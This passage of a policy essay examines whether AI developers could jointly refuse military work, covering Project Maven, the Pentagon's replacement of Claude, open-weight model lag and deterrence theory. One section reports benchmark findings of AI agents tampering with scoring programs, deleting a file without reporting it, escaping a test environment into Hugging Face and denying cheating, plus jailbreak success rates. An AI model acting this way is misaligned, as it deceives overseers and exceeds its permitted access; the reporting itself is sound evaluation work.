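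Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed an exemption for AI companies. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let developers share information about listed dangers. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release or use of AI, if their only purpose was to reduce those dangers and they notified the Justice Department in advance. The listed dangers include theft by China, attacks on infrastructure, loss of human control, and help with nuclear, biological or offensive cyber weapons, but not misuse by the US military.

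Developers could try to fit a narrow limit under the bill anyway. The clause on offensive cyber weapons makes no exception for American ones, so developers might agree not to let anyone use their models to build such weapons. They would have to prove in court that they made the agreement in good faith and solely for a purpose the bill allows. The attorney general could still block the agreement by showing that it was likely to increase the listed dangers overall, and would presumably argue that it helped China. An agreement to prevent mass surveillance of Americans would fit none of the bill's categories.

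The sponsors' summary, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), lists boycotts among the bill's prohibitions, but the bill's boycott clause applies only to sharing information, not to agreements that limit use. A court might have to decide which the senators meant. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. AIP's record of the separate bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, shows only its introduction on July 23.

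The Pentagon wants some cooperation between competitors too. Michael Cadenazzi, its head of industrial policy, hopes to use voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act to let companies "essentially collude" on supply problems that the Pentagon gives them, according to *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026). Because the government has to sponsor these agreements, they don't protect companies that want to refuse to work with it.

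Without an exemption, each developer would be safest to publicly announce its own refusal and hope that the others did the same. Their employees have more freedom, since an open letter from people at several companies is not an agreement between those companies. But a public statement is easy to abandon. OpenAI supported Anthropic's red lines and still signed its own deal.

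## Who would supply the military instead?

Galliott warned that if responsible companies give up weapons work, "a less reputable manufacturer" may take it over. People now say the same about AI, usually to argue that careful developers should keep working with the military. The Pentagon has twice lost a leading developer from an important AI project, Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026. Other companies took over the work both times, but it is much harder to show that they were less careful.

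### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a small contract for Google, worth at least $9 million, though leaked emails showed managers expected it to grow to as much as $250 million a year. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against it in the spring of 2018, and around a dozen resigned. On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

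The Pentagon had replacements by then. Luckey's company Anduril was already working on Maven in March 2019. That month, The Intercept reported that another company, one Google did not name, would take over Google's part and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. In December, Business Insider identified Palantir as the successor. Microsoft and Amazon also took Maven subcontracts. As far as is publicly known, Google's departure caused no serious interruption, and the project grew into the Maven Smart System.

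Google's restraint lasted less than seven years. A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. That October, Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles. But it won a share of the successor contract in 2022. In February 2025 it deleted the promises about weapons and surveillance, and five months later it signed its prototype contract with the Pentagon. Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, explained the change to the principles by saying that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI.

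Project Maven continued after Google's staff kept the company out of it. If one company withdraws by itself, its competitors earn the money it gave up, and its later executives may not share the scruples of those who withdrew.

### The replacement of Claude

Claude looked harder to replace because it was the only frontier model on the classified networks. Vincent reported that Michael has since called it a mistake that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model". The March 5 order gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and that period ended on September 1.

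Removing Claude took slightly longer. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of the switch. By September 10 it was 90% complete, and Michael said the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Outlook Business reported that a government lawyer had given September 30 as the target for finishing. In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Palantir's Sankar confirmed on October 11 that the Pentagon had replaced Claude and said this had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

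The Pentagon took about seven months to replace the model it depended on most. The first two-thirds of the work took roughly three months, and the next quarter took almost as long, perhaps because officials left the hardest systems until last. But the pace may be a poor measure of technical difficulty, because a court had blocked some of the government's measures since March.

The reports of a painless switch come from people with a stake in it. Michael ran the migration, and Sankar's company profits from software that lets customers change models. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than either. The users were probably comparing new models with an old one, since Anthropic had little chance to update Claude on those networks after February. Nobody has published a test of how well the military's systems worked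 before and after the switch.

Officials also do not seem to have considered every Anthropic model replaceable. Judge Lin noted in August that the government was still discussing the use of the company's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work.

### What would be left if everyone refused

Neither case is much evidence of what an industry-wide refusal would do, because the Pentagon had other good suppliers both times. In 2018 many companies could train software to recognize a truck in a video, and Google had given away TensorFlow, the programming library its engineers used for Maven. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had models about as good as Claude and wanted the business. If they had refused too, the Pentagon would have had neither their models nor their engineers' help installing them.

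The Pentagon is now better prepared in one respect, because it has practice switching suppliers. Stan reports that Pentagon users already choose among several models, including open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

At first the military would keep using the copies of the models already on its networks. The developers might argue that its right to use them had ended with the contracts, but they could not switch the copies off.

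The military would turn next to open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of AI benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

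The Pentagon is unlikely to plan operations with a Chinese model, so for its purposes the lag is closer to six months than to three. The lag also depends a good deal on when developers release model weights. Amazon published Ergo's only on December 1. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out in early November, and it fell another 29 days behind over the following month because time passed.

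Suppose the leading developers had all refused at the beginning of December. If American open-weight models stay about six months behind the leading models, the copies already delivered would be the Pentagon's best models until about June 2027. By then a new open-weight model should match them, and the Pentagon could switch to it. From then on, the Pentagon would stay roughly six months behind instead of falling further back.

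This calculation depends on somebody continuing to publish such models. Amazon and Nvidia both do, and both have agreements to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. If they did not join the refusal, they would be the obvious replacements and could also supply engineers. If they did join, the weights they had already published would remain available, but the Pentagon could not count on new ones. An open-weight license can forbid military use, but may do little to prevent it. In 2024 researchers linked to China's army described a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama, whose terms at the time prohibited military use.

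Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. A military on good terms with the developers might get such models early, as the National Security Agency reportedly did with Mythos. An industry-wide refusal would also end that early access, a loss the public scores do not measure.

In cybersecurity the gap is wider. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares models for the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If the Pentagon had relied on open-weight models but refused to use Chinese ones, it would have been at least that far behind. Ergo came out later and may have changed this.

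### What six months costs

One way to translate months into abilities uses the length of the tasks a model can finish. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures this by the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. If that length doubles every *D* months, a model that lags by *L* months can handle tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits this kind of curve to METR's data. The task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, and open models are about 4.4 months behind, so closed models can do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. By the same formula, Ergo's lag of almost six months would give a factor of about 2.1. When the leading models can do a job that takes a person 12 hours, the Pentagon's could do one that takes a little under six. This is only a rough guide, because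 Ergo's lag comes from a different index. A fixed lag also produces a larger gap in task length as the field speeds up. If task length doubled every 3.9 months, which is Mozilla's figure for open models, the factor would be 2.8.

Such a difference hardly matters for much military work. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, judges that either kind of model can handle tasks that take under eight hours, which covers travel forms, summaries and most other office work. The official who needed four hours on government systems for work that took 20 minutes at home blamed missing features, such as inbox access. A newer model would not have supplied them.

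Even in targeting, the military might keep most of the benefit. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If that is right, the work takes roughly a thousandth of the labor it used to, and a somewhat weaker model could probably preserve much of that saving. By Raschka's measure, Ergo scores higher than any model that was on public sale when the war with Iran began in February, so the AI that the US military used at the start of that war was probably weaker than what anyone can download today. Ergo's score does not prove that it could do Claude's work on Maven, but it makes it hard to believe that a six-month lag would leave the military helpless.

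The lag would do more harm where an opponent is also using AI. An attacker with the newest model may find a flaw in a network that the defender's older model missed, even if the older model would have been the best in the world a few months earlier.

### Contractors and government laboratories

Defense contractors could keep the rest of the system running, but they would not replace the models, which even Palantir gets from other companies. Contractors that want their own language model usually adapt an existing one. In 2024, for example, Scale AI made Defense Llama by further training Meta's open-weight Llama 3 for military work. A military that fell back on contractors would therefore mostly be using open-weight models with better support.

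The national laboratories, which design the country's nuclear weapons and run some of its largest computers, could try to train a model from scratch. They have scientists with security clearances and long experience of secret work, but they have far less computing power than the leading developers and lack people who have trained a frontier model. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, has about 44,000 processors suited to AI and exists mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. By 2025, xAI had installed some 200,000 AI chips at one site in Memphis. Los Alamos turned to OpenAI that year for an advanced model to run on its own supercomputer.

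A public body can build a language model. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the code. But that model was never near the frontier, and no government laboratory is publicly known to have trained a frontier model. An American effort would have far more money, and Congress could give it chips that now go to private companies. It would still probably need years to reach the frontier, and in the meantime the military would rely on open-weight models.

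Dees, the retired general who wants the Pentagon to control its own AI, suggests that the government could lead the development itself, work with research institutions, or have someone create open-weight models for defense. He argues that the United States builds its own ships and designs its own weapons, and should treat AI the same way. The comparison works against him, since private shipyards and contractors do most of that work. Those suppliers depend on the government for much of their income, while the leading AI developers sell mainly to civilians, which is why they could afford to refuse.

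### Are the substitutes less careful?

A company that refuses on moral grounds is likely to have more scruples about the work than the company that replaces it, but its models are not necessarily more reliable. The best public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores them. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model goes through 25 scenarios, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

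InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports some of the results below, and the others come from Gray Swan directly:

| Model | Developer | Developer's position at the Pentagon | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Supplier | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Removed | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Supplier | 8.0% |
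| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | Supplier | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | Supplier | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Supplier | 62.8% |

If these rates carried over to military work, a user who moved from Claude to ChatGPT would have a more trustworthy tool, and one who moved to Grok would have a much less trustworthy one. Anthropic's departure could therefore have made the military's AI safer or more dangerous, depending on which model each office chose. Google's results vary so much between models that the supplier's name is a poor guide to how trustworthy a model is.

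An industry-wide refusal looks worse by this measure. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst cheaters, though Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were worse. Nvidia's Nemotron is one of the most likely substitutes. In November, Gray Swan held a separate contest in which people tried to trick models into breaking their rules, and a version of Nemotron was the easiest of 24 models to trick. People succeeded in 11.4% of attempts on it, compared with 0.3% for the most resistant model, an OpenAI model.

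In July, the research group FAR.AI found similar differences when it measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), less than $300 was enough to break the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks. Such safeguards matter less once the military has the weights, because it can train the refusals out of the model. An industry-wide refusal meant to prevent misuse could leave the Pentagon with models that have no working safeguards and no outside developer to notice their faults. Dees would answer that the Pentagon could at least inspect such models. It could test them as much as it liked, but nobody can yet tell from a model's parameters how it will behave in a war.

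None of these tests covers military use. Gray Swan covers nine areas of risk, including security, bias and biological weapons, but not targeting, intelligence analysis or war planning. It also tested the developers' ordinary releases, while the Pentagon uses versions adapted for government. Whether a model cheats on programming tasks might not predict how well it can tell a tank from a school bus.

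Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the opposite inference, that cheating on small tasks is a warning about important ones. Some support comes from Anthropic research, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. In military use, an agent that has to clear a backlog of surveillance images might mark them as reviewed without looking at them. But a low score doesn't guarantee good behavior either. OpenAI has the best result in the table, yet in July a group of its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in connection with a cybersecurity test. That month, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated and that most would not admit it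 when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

The Pentagon probably has better evidence from its own tests of new models, but it has not published the results. Results for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Nemotron on the same tasks would show whether the military's new suppliers are less reliable than the one it lost.

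## How much does advanced AI add to deterrence?

If all the leading developers refused, the Pentagon would probably end up about six months behind the frontier, with less trustworthy models. People who call this dangerous are usually thinking of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making an opponent expect it to fail or to bring losses that outweigh the gains. For frontier AI to deter a rival, it has to improve how the US military would fight. The rival then has to know about the improvement, conclude that an attack has become less promising, and hold back for that reason. Good evidence shows that AI speeds up military work, but the evidence gets weaker with each later step.

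One firm's refusal hardly affects deterrence. When the Pentagon replaced Claude, rivals had little reason to think the United States had become weaker.

### What AI has done for military performance

The best evidence is on targeting. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had practiced with Maven for several years. About 20 people could match targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps did this before Claude ran on Maven, mostly with image recognition and software that put scattered data on one screen. So frontier models account for only part of what AI has added to targeting, and the military would keep the rest if the developers of those models refused to work with it.

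The war with Iran was a much larger test. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites The Washington Post, which partly credited AI for the pace. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the military could have hit without AI.

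These totals are a poor measure of deterrence, which succeeds when an attack never happens. The United States and Israel started this war, so the strikes did not prevent one, and they did not end it quickly either. By July the US commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A rival watching the war may have concluded that the US military can hit 13,000 targets in a month without achieving its goals.

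Public figures on AI in intelligence work mostly show how widely people use the tools. Harper (2026) reports that more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, and Croxton (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Analysts surely save time when they no longer have to switch between several programs, but there is no public record of how often AI has warned them of something they would have missed.

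AI can also speed up mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody had challenged, and that AI that copies current practice would spread those assumptions faster. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm when the military first used it in Somalia.

Model quality matters most in cyber operations. In September 2026 an American developer tested the newest open-weight model from China's Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee, the model could build complete exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) without human help. It did this about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.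 The committees also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model. AI also helps defenders. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that organizers had planted in software and patched 43 of them.

The best-known result in logistics comes from DART, a scheduling program the US military used in 1990 to help move troops and supplies to the Persian Gulf. DARPA later said the savings had repaid its 30 years of spending on AI. No comparable figure is public for frontier AI.

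### Adoption may matter more than the model

In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and many of the French tanks had thicker armor and better guns. Germany won partly because it grouped its tanks in their own divisions and gave them radios. Several recent studies suggest that organization will matter as much with AI. Black (2026) writes in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* that AI's effect on the balance of power will depend on social, organizational, cultural and doctrinal factors. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), writing for the research organization RAND, find that the US military may have to change its traditional way of operating to benefit from AI.

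Goldman and Grossman (2026) call the rush to deploy AI "the wrong race". They think the advantage will go to the military that can collect and process data, build good models from it, and get those models into its systems. A slightly better chatbot does not help an analyst if it cannot access the analyst's data.

If this argument is right, a six-month lag hurts the Pentagon less than it seems to. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, and an organization that changes models that slowly is often not using the newest one anyway. But Hegseth wants the military to have new models within 30 days of release, and a lag would hurt more as the Pentagon gets closer to that goal.

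### What China's military is buying

China is the rival that most advocates of military AI want to deter. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. In many of them, the PLA sought ways to detect US ships and submarines or to counter US satellites. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA also wanted programs to help officers make decisions, partly because it does not trust their judgment. Most of the requests had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The requests do not show whether it received anything that works.

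The PLA gets its language models from civilian companies. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system that could translate, analyze flight paths and compare images. It also describes a request for one to command a group of unmanned vehicles. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a project in which open-weight models from four Chinese companies had to run on an internal network with no internet connection. The Pentagon would have to work in roughly the same way after an industry-wide refusal, though with American models.

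PLA experts disagree about how useful the models are. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* judged in October 2025 that adoption was still early. It cites Chinese research in which a compact DeepSeek model sometimes gave risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The House committees found no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

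American models also help China's army indirectly. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that found wide use of distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but researchers at a university with close links to the weapons industry used it anyway. If the whole industry refused to work with the US military, the PLA could still distill American models that the US military could no longer buy. The Pentagon could try distillation too, though it might have to break the developers' terms of use.

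### Would a rival notice?

A military advantage in AI may help to win a war without doing much to prevent it if rivals cannot see the advantage. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, stresses that deterrence depends on what the adversary believes. It is difficult to convince a rival that a model is good, because the rival cannot observe its quality the way it can count warships from space. Even developers cannot fully explain a model's output, and militaries have reasons to keep their best tools secret. If the Pentagon demonstrated a new way into a Chinese network, for example, China could close it.

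A public, industry-wide refusal to work with the Pentagon would be riskier than its direct military effects suggest, because China's leaders might overestimate the damage. They may not know how much frontier AI helps the Pentagon, but they would learn from the news that it had lost its suppliers. The Pentagon would then have trouble proving that its remaining models were good enough.

China's own AI might also be wrong about the situation. Some of the systems the PLA has requested would collect news and social media from around the world and predict political events. Probasco and colleagues warn that the United States may need new ways of sending diplomatic and military signals if Chinese leaders come to rely on such systems. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the PLA's newspaper has warned about a related problem, models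 that alter facts to suit their users' biases. Such a model's output might support a commander's existing belief that the Americans are weak.

### When better AI would change a decision

A simple model shows what it takes to deter an attack. Suppose a rival's leaders put their chance of success at *p*. They would gain *V* if they won and lose *C* if they failed, and they expect *S* if they do not attack at all. They attack if

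*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* > *S*.

If *V* and *C* are both 100 and *S* is zero, they attack when *p* is above 0.5. Suppose American AI lowers their estimate of *p* by 0.1. If it falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the AI prevents a war. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.7, they still attack, and if it falls from 0.3 to 0.2, they would not have attacked anyway. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside Beijing knows the real ones. But in this model, even a real military advantage prevents a war only when the rival's decision is close.

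Nuclear weapons make *C*, the rival's loss if its attack fails, far larger. If *C* is 1,000 instead of 100, the rival needs a 91% chance of success before it attacks, and a modest change in *p* hardly matters. This is a good reason to doubt that a six-month lag in AI would tempt anyone to attack American cities. The argument is weaker for Taiwan, because China may doubt that the United States would start a nuclear war to defend the island. Deterrence there depends more on conventional forces, so AI could matter more.

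Scharre (2026), a specialist in military technology, doubts that AI will give the United States the kind of lead it once had in stealth and precision weapons. Drones and AI are becoming cheap enough for small states and armed groups to use against American forces, as Iran has shown. If he is right, people who favor supplying AI to the military should not promise that frontier AI will restore American dominance, but they can still argue that the military needs it to avoid falling behind.

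### When a lead invites an attack

A large American lead could also make war more likely by making a rival afraid to wait. In the same model, suppose China expects an American lead in AI to leave it open to blackmail, so that *S* falls from zero to −40. China would now attack if it thought its chance of success was above 30%. American AI that lowered China's estimate from 55% to 45% would then not deter it.

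*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how such a fear could arise. Today a country that tried to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once would have to find its submarines and mobile launchers, hit them within minutes, and shoot down any missiles the enemy could still launch. This has been too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country buying interceptors runs out of money first. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design and engineering work in aerospace and cut costs about tenfold or more. If interceptors cost $100,000 each, a country could afford tens of thousands of them, plus enough radar satellites to search the oceans for submarines.

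Before any of this was finished, the rival could build more missiles, plan to launch them at the first warning, sabotage the leader's AI projects or bomb its data centers. Pimpale adds that attacks on AI projects would work only if they came before the leader had trained its best models.

The forecast may be wrong, since building thousands of satellites takes factories and rockets as well as engineers. Edward Geist, whose work Lonergan discusses, expects AI to improve military deception, which would make weapons easier to hide and help nuclear deterrence survive. But a mistaken fear could still start a war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash study when a state might strike to keep a rival from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human abilities. They conclude, as quoted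 in the newsletter Import AI, that an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also think the first state to get AGI will stay ahead. Predd, Chessen and Smith ran exercises for RAND, described in *Infinite Potential* (2025), in which participants who believed in such a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses.

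An industry-wide refusal might ease this fear, but probably not by much. The companies would still build models for civilian customers, and Beijing could reasonably expect Washington to seize those models in a crisis.

### The "Superintelligence Strategy" proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could promote stability between states pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They argue that a state which saw a rival about to build such a system would have strong reasons to stop it. It could begin with spying and cyberattacks, and in the worst case bomb the data centers. If every major power knows this, none can expect to reach superintelligence alone and use it to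 dominate the others, so each has a reason not to try. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks on other countries.

Karp and Sankar want AI to deter an invasion, but MAIM is meant to deter an AI project, so it gives only qualified support to supplying the Pentagon with AI. The United States would need good intelligence and cyber tools to detect a dangerous Chinese project and credibly threaten it, and frontier AI would improve both kinds of tools. But by the same reasoning, an American attempt to get far ahead would invite sabotage.

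Lonergan doubts that states could make such threats clearly, because they would have to say which project crosses the line when nobody knows what the last step to superintelligence looks like. A state that expected an enormous advantage might also go ahead despite the threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence more promising than an open race but argues that sabotage would probably slow AI progress without stopping it for good. If data centers became resistant to cyberattack, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which the paper calls "dangerously unstable".

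Frelinger and Mueller (2026) prefer a strategy they call "AGI Rideout". The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival builds. A rival would then gain less from getting AGI first, and Washington would have less reason to panic if that happened. This seems the safer plan, because it does not require anyone to guess when a rival's project has become intolerable. It still depends on the government having good AI for defense, so it would be harder to carry out if the whole industry refused to work with the military.

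### Six months behind, or without AI altogether

A refusal would be unlikely to leave the US military without advanced AI, since the Pentagon could fall back on older and open-weight models. Many warnings about refusal instead describe a military with no advanced AI facing one that has plenty, which would be a serious weakness. Even Pimpale's scenario requires a lasting lead. Pimpale's longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead before it could disarm a nuclear rival. A steady lag of six months is a much smaller problem, unless AI progress becomes so fast that six months is a decisive lead.

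How much a lag matters also depends on the task. These are rough judgments, because no public test has measured most of these losses:

| Military use | Six months behind | No advanced AI at all |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an attack | Analysts miss some faint signs | Surprise attacks look more promising |
| Defending networks | Dangerous if the attacker has a newer model | Very dangerous |
| Shooting down drones and missiles | Little change, since specialized systems do this work | Severe if the specialized AI is lost too |
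| Choosing targets | Little change for fixed sites | Slower strikes and far more staff |
| Attacking networks | Fewer unknown flaws to exploit | A large loss, but one a rival may not see |
| Logistics | Very little change | Slower movement of troops and supplies |

Warning and defense contribute most directly to deterrence, because they make an attack more likely to fail without giving the other side a reason to strike first. Better targeting can also deter by increasing the damage an enemy would suffer in a war, but the United States can already do enormous damage with its existing weapons. Some work that sounds defensive is not, such as a program that tracks submarines, which may give warning of an attack but also threatens the weapons a rival relies on for retaliation.

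A refusal would probably do the most harm to network defense. Developers could reduce that harm by continuing to find and fix flaws in military software while refusing all other military work. They would then still be supplying the military, but under very strict limits. They would also have to keep control of the model themselves, because the Pentagon could also use it to find flaws in software it wants to attack.

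## How rivals respond when one side holds back

If an industry-wide refusal put the Pentagon six months behind, China might push harder to exploit the gap, or it might ease off because it would have less to fear. The political scientist Robert Jervis described both reactions in the 1970s. A refusal by one firm would hardly provoke either.

### Two kinds of rival

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares Jervis's two models. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to an aggressor and expects better behavior in return. The aggressor concludes that threats work, demands more, and ignores later warnings because it no longer believes them. In the spiral model, a state threatens a rival that is only frightened or angry. The rival arms, the first state decides that it was too mild and arms further, and two countries with minor differences end up close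 to war. Firmness is therefore the better policy under the deterrence model, and conciliation under the spiral model.

Spirals grow out of the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure and prompt them to arm. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the British navy as an example. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its shipping, but the same fleet could raid any country's coast and cut off its trade, whatever Britain intended.

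Even two states that both prefer peace can fall into this trap. Jervis compares them to hunters who will all eat well if they work together to catch a stag. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing, so a hunter who doubts his companions chases a rabbit too. An aggressor, by contrast, most wants to be armed while its rival is not.

Suppose the United States can hold back or arm, and does not know which kind of rival it faces. These invented scores show how good each outcome would be for the United States:

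| | Rival is an aggressor | Rival wants only security |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | −10 (the rival exploits it) | 0 (both save the cost of a race) |
| United States arms | −4 (a costly standoff) | −3 (a race neither wanted) |

If *q* is the probability that the rival is an aggressor, holding back scores −10*q* on average and arming scores −4*q* − 3(1 − *q*). Holding back is better only when *q* is below one third. But if the United States could withstand the rival's cheating well enough to score −5 instead of −10, holding back would be better for any *q* below three quarters.

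Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state can wait to see what a rival does if it could survive the rival's cheating, but it has to assume the worst if one blow could destroy it. So a government that can't read its rival's intentions should at least ask how much it would lose by misjudging them.

The MIT note also suggests ways to tell the two kinds of rival apart, such as asking whether the rival has larger aims than it admits and whether it considers itself an aggressor. For China, these tests support conflicting policies. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it may want to change the status quo without thinking of itself as an aggressor, and according to the note, firmness is more dangerous with such a state. But the note also says that strong states are more likely to read a concession as a sign of fear, and that a concession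 is riskier if it enables the rival to take more. A lead in AI might enable China to do that.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

On September 23, 1949, President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Several American physicists and politicians, most persistently Edward Teller, wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen nuclei and produce a far larger explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear program, asked its scientific advisers whether to build one. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the group.

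The eight advisers who met on October 29 and 30, 1949, all opposed an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, though they recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield. The General Advisory Committee (1949) argued that a hydrogen bomb's power had no upper limit, so nobody could confine its effects to military targets, and that it "might become a weapon of genocide". Nobody yet had a workable design, though the advisers put the chance of producing one within five years at better than even.

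They also considered what would happen if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb anyway. They wrote that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used the weapon, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In Jervis's terms, they thought the country could withstand being exploited.

The advisers disagreed about what to offer Moscow. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally and set an example. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that even without inspectors, the United States would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

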